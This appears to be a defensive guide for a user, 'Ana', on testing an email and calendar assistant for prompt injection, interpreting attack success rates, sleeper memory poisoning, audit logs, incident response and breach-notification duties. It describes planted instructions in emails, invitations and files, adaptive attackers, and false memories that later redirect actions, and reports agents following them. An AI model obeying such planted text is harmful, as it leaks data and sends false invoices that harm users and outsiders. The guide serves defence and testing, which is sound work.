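Ana can run a small test before she connects anything real:

1. Create a new mailbox and calendar, and several invented contacts whose addresses she controls.
2. Connect the assistant with exactly the permissions, memory setting and approval rules she plans to use. Do this in a separate browser profile, so that the assistant can't reach her real accounts through a session that is already signed in.
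3. Add ordinary messages and a few invented secrets, such as an account number that appears nowhere else. If one turns up in an outgoing message, the assistant has leaked it.
4. Give the assistant ordinary tasks with no hostile text present, and record how many it completes.
5. Repeat the tasks with test text planted in an email, an invitation and a shared file. The text should ask for something harmless but easy to see, such as inviting another dummy contact.
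6. Remove the planted text, start a new conversation and give the assistant a related task, in case its memory has kept the instruction.
7. Check the sent folder, calendar, mail rules and sharing settings for what actually happened.

The last step matters because an assistant's report of its own actions is weak evidence. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) used the same kind of check in simulated services, looking at whether the calendar contained the attacker's event or a file was gone.

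Ana can't just ask the assistant whether an email looks hostile, either. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models web pages with planted instructions, once to classify and once to use in a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the instructions, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked to classify it.

With a dummy account, Ana can see emails and invitations but not web requests from the vendor's servers, so she could miss a leak like ShadowLeak. A passing result also goes out of date. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* found that personal agents that learn from use became less resistant to injection, so Ana should retest every few months, and whenever the vendor changes the model or she adds a connector.

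Published benchmarks cover far more attacks than Ana could try herself, but most need a developer to run them. An employer with technical staff can run them, and Ana can look for published results on the model her assistant uses. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) compares several benchmarks. InjecAgent covers harmful actions and theft of private data, and WASP distinguishes attacks that made some progress from those that reached their goal. The best models now resist fixed sets of attacks too well for those sets to tell them apart. But in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that even the most robust model they tested resisted a persistent automated attacker in only 66% of scenarios.

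### Counting harm to other people

AgentDojo records completed tasks as well as successful attacks, and Ana should do the same, because a defence that stops the agent from working also stops attacks. *LivePI* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate for its defence, and little loss in performance when the defended agent was tested on 123 ordinary tasks.

She should also note who each successful attack would have harmed. Wang, Li and colleagues did this for shopping agents in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), testing separate attacks on the user, on sellers and on the shopping site. Planted text achieved the attacker's goal in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Attacks on sellers succeeded most often, although the sellers had not chosen to use an agent. Attacks on users worked about half the time and mostly did not disrupt the shopping task, so a user who checked only that the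 order had gone through would have missed them.

Each run of Ana's test therefore has one of four results:

| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | Ana sees nothing wrong, and Ben may be the one harmed | Ana sees a failure but may not suspect an attack |
| Attack failed | The result she wants | The assistant resisted but was no help |

The top left result can be common. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted rules that an agent had saved to memory would affect a later task. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to use a different company name in expense summaries. Even if somebody deletes the note, weeks of summaries could still name the wrong company as the one to reimburse. The tests covered OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models. Where the agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the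 rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In 56%, it also completed the task without odd behaviour, such as going round in circles. With OpenClaw, attacks aimed at outsiders and attacks aimed at the user worked equally often, just under 80% of the time.

These rates cover only cases in which the agent saved the rule. The test also made saving likely, because the user asked the agent to adopt a working convention. The models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old. The rates are therefore a poor forecast for Ana, but they still give good reason not to treat a finished task as a sign of safety.

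### Reading a success rate

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If Ana gets ten hostile emails a year, her yearly risk at the same rate is about 5%. A company with a thousand employees like her would face 10,000 attempts a year and should expect about 50 to succeed.

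An assistant that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If 20 attacks all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. After 200 failures it could still be as high as 1.5%, and at that rate another 200 attacks would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. Chen and colleagues tried 1,024 attacks with text found mostly on real websites, then had a program revise each one up to 64 times based on what the agent did. The middle column of this table shows the formula applied to the result for the unrevised attacks.

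| Model | First try, original text | 64 independent tries, by the formula | Up to 64 adapted tries, observed | Observed, for attacks that had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 31% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 32% | 95% | 91% |

The formula badly underestimates the danger for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, as one would expect if the revised attacks got better. It overestimates the danger for Claude Sonnet 5, probably because attacks on some tasks hardly ever succeeded, as in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5. Ranking the models by first-try rates would also have been misleading, because Sonnet 5 was easier to attack than GPT-5.5 on the first try but much harder under persistent attack.

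Adapting doesn't always help the attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an early Google test on jailbreaks, where users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Ten adaptive turns did no better than ten independent repeats of the first turn. So Ana should look for a result that states how many tries the attacker had and whether they could learn from failure, and she should distrust any extrapolation from a single try.

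The rate also depends on what the testers counted as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same type of attack, requests translated into less common languages, in different ways. It succeeded 96% of the time if any answer without a refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers counted as successes for one model only translated the request back into English. Testers can avoid most of this problem by checking what changed in the accounts.

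No published figure defines when an assistant is safe enough. Ana can set her own standard before the test, based on how much harm a failure would do. For payments and changes to sharing, she should want ordinary software to block the action, and treat even one failure of the block as a fault to fix. She might accept a few misleading summaries in a hundred, as long as she opens important emails herself. She also needs to set a minimum success rate for ordinary tasks, because if the assistant keeps failing at them, she will be tempted to widen its permissions.

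### Planted memories that act later

Step 6 of Ana's test looks for an attack that *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only a document, web page or email that the assistant reads, and uses it to try to get the assistant to save a false fact about its user. If the assistant does, the false fact then affects a later conversation in which the attacker takes no part.

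The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories to make 700 test cases. In 500, the memory was supposed to change how the assistant talked or what it believed about the user, and in 200 it was supposed to change what the assistant did. They tested each of six models in two ways, once with the model managing its own memory and once with a separate program managing it. To study the later effects, they placed false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the document. Half of these concerned the same subject as the false memory. These are the ranges across the six models for memories meant to change actions:

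| Stage | Later task on a related subject | Later task on an unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves the false memory | 5.5% to 97% | The same, since saving comes first |
| It retrieves the memory later | 94% to 98% | 13% to 18% |
| It acts on the memory, once retrieved | 60% to 89% | 6% to 17% |
| All three happen | 3% to 66% | 0% to 5% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 60% to 89% range, but that covers only conversations in which the memory was already in the model's context, so the last row is the better guide to risk. Most of the difference between models came at the first stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved about 6% of these false memories, yet it acted on 60% of the related ones it retrieved. A model that rarely saves false memories may still act on one that does get saved.

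Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the method works on real products but doesn't measure how often. With stricter standing instructions, Claude and Gemini saved almost no false memories. The instructions were less reliable on other models. On Kimi-K2.6, an attack adapted to the instructions raised the rate of saving false memories about behaviour from 6% to 65%.

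An attacker can plant a memory that looks like an ordinary preference, such as a note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain site. Anyone inspecting an assistant's memory has to check whether each entry is true, as well as whether it reads like an instruction.

### Signs of misuse, and what the logs record

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, so Ana should look for several close together in time.

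| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to people Ana has never written to | Sent and deleted mail | A new supplier |
| A mail rule that forwards, hides or deletes messages | Mail settings | A rule she made years ago |
| A memory entry with a preference or standing order that isn't hers | The assistant's memory page or files | The assistant misunderstood her |
| A burst of invitations | Calendar and sent mail | A group meeting that moved |
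| A sharing link or edit she didn't ask for | File history | A colleague's change |

Assistants write most memory entries themselves, so an entry Ana didn't type is weak evidence of a compromise. An outside address or account number in the entry is stronger evidence.

Organisations can check these signs against logs. For Copilot, Microsoft records who used it, when, which files and emails it accessed, and whether it read, created or changed them. The log also marks any item in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. The list of accessed items is especially useful because it may contain both the hostile email and the documents the email exposed. But the log doesn't keep the full text of requests and answers, according to TechInformed. Investigators have to get that text, and the contents of Copilot's memory, through Microsoft's separate tools for legal searches.

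Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for investigating suspected compromises. Investigators first establish who used the assistant and when, then what it accessed, before considering the alerts. This order makes sense because an alert proves little by itself. TechInformed reports that Microsoft treats a jailbreak flag as a possible attack, not a confirmed one, and considers more than 50 Copilot events in an hour from one user worth checking, though a heavy user could produce that many. An attack that evaded the detector, as EchoLeak did, would raise no flag.

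Anthropic offers Claude's business customers two kinds of record, which this table sets beside Microsoft's Copilot log:

| Record | What it contains | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit log | User, time, items accessed, detected injections | No full text, and Microsoft keeps it for 180 days by default |
| Claude audit-log export | Account and administrative events | Covers 180 days, without the titles or contents of chats |
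| Claude Compliance API | Requests, answers and tool calls, including sessions in the Cowork and Claude Code agents | Enterprise customers only, and the agent sessions are in beta |

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists further gaps, such as Claude Code on the web. Anthropic advises administrators to turn recording on before anyone gets access, because they can't recover unrecorded activity later. Its live feed of Cowork events also sends nothing until an administrator sets it up.

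These records are for administrators. A private user usually has only the chat history, the sent folder, the calendar, the list of connected apps in the account settings and any memory page the assistant provides. Even a full log shows only that the assistant read an email at 10:02 and wrote to a stranger at 10:03, not that the email caused the message.

### What to do, in order

Ana can act without proof of an attack. The unofficial *Agent Behavioral Incident Response Playbook*, written for Microsoft's agents, counts any email that nobody intended or approved as an incident.

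1. Stop everything outgoing. Pause the assistant and its scheduled tasks, using the vendor's controls, because a compromised assistant may not obey a request to stop. This comes first because every further message could harm somebody else. Ana should not delete the assistant yet, since that could destroy evidence. If a payment request has already gone out, she should phone the recipient now.
2. Revoke its tokens. A pause depends on the assistant's own software, whereas a mail provider can refuse a revoked token whatever the assistant does. Ana should first note the name, permissions and date of each connection, because the entry may vanish when she removes it. She should also end signed-in browser sessions and cancel any API keys.
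3. Save the logs. Cleaning up changes or removes evidence, and old records expire. Ana needs copies of the suspicious email, the messages the assistant sent, its memory and the mail rules. Company exports can take time, and the download link for Anthropic's works for only 24 hours.
4. Inspect memory and rules. A forwarding rule keeps running after the assistant has lost its access. Ana should also check the account's recovery address, and the phone numbers in her contacts, before she relies on them.
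5. Trace shared files. She should list everything the assistant wrote since the first suspicious event and restore earlier versions, since an infected file could compromise the assistant again. She should do this by hand, without another assistant reading the files.
6. Warn contacts by another channel. A warning from the compromised account looks just like another message from the attacker. Ana can phone the people on the list she made earlier, starting with anyone who might pay money or open a file. She should give the dates affected and ask them to keep their own assistants away from those messages.
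7. Restore access in stages. Ana can start with an empty memory and read-only access, repeat the dummy-account test, then allow drafts and finally sending. If something goes wrong again, she will have a better idea of which permission allowed it, and less will have been at risk.

### Why a new password may not be enough

An assistant with an OAuth token doesn't use the password, so changing the password shuts the assistant out only if the service also cancels the token. Services differ on this. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels both access and refresh tokens for apps that can read mail, except programs built on Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own services. Some mail sessions also continue until their token expires, usually within an hour.

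When Google (2016) introduced the policy for business customers, it limited the policy to tokens that included a mail permission. Ana therefore can't rely on it to disconnect an assistant that has access only to her calendar or files.

On other services, a password change may revoke less access. CircleCI, a service for software developers, warns that sessions opened through another provider, such as GitHub, stay active after a password reset until they expire or someone revokes them. A bug can also leave access open, as in a 2026 flaw that Miggo describes in the database program NocoDB. The code that was supposed to cancel OAuth tokens after a password change was empty, so an attacker's token kept working after the owner thought the account was safe.

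Ana should still change the password if the assistant could have seen it or read emailed login codes. But she should revoke the tokens herself and then check that the connection is gone.

### Who has to be told

For organisations, the best-known duty to report a breach comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers any breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, which would include an assistant emailing a customer list to a stranger. Under Article 33, the organisation that decides how to use the data must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the organisation to tell the people affected as well.

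The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, not when the attack happens, and the organisation can send missing details later. A vendor that handles the data on the organisation's behalf must notify the organisation without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, so organisations should check which rule is in force. Every US state has its own notification law, and client contracts may set shorter deadlines.

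The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so if Ana's assistant leaks messages from her friends, she generally has no duty under it to notify a regulator. Her friends still have just as much reason to want to know. The exemption doesn't cover her if she runs a business from the same mailbox. If the assistant could reach her employer's data, she should tell her employer at once, because it may have to notify others.

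It is much less clear who pays for the damage. Suppose Ben's company pays a false invoice that Ana's assistant sent. Ben could blame Ana for giving the assistant permission to send, Ana could blame the vendor for a product that followed a stranger's instructions, and the vendor could point to its warnings and the liability limits in its terms. Ben's company might also have to explain why it didn't phone to check.

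Existing law settles only parts of this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for itself. That makes it harder for a principal to disown an assistant, but the case involved no attacker, and the airline had offered the chatbot to the public. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to injury, property damage and the loss of private data files, but not to purely financial loss, so it probably wouldn't help Ben recover the money. His claim would depend on national law, the contracts, and any evidence in the saved logs of who approved the message.
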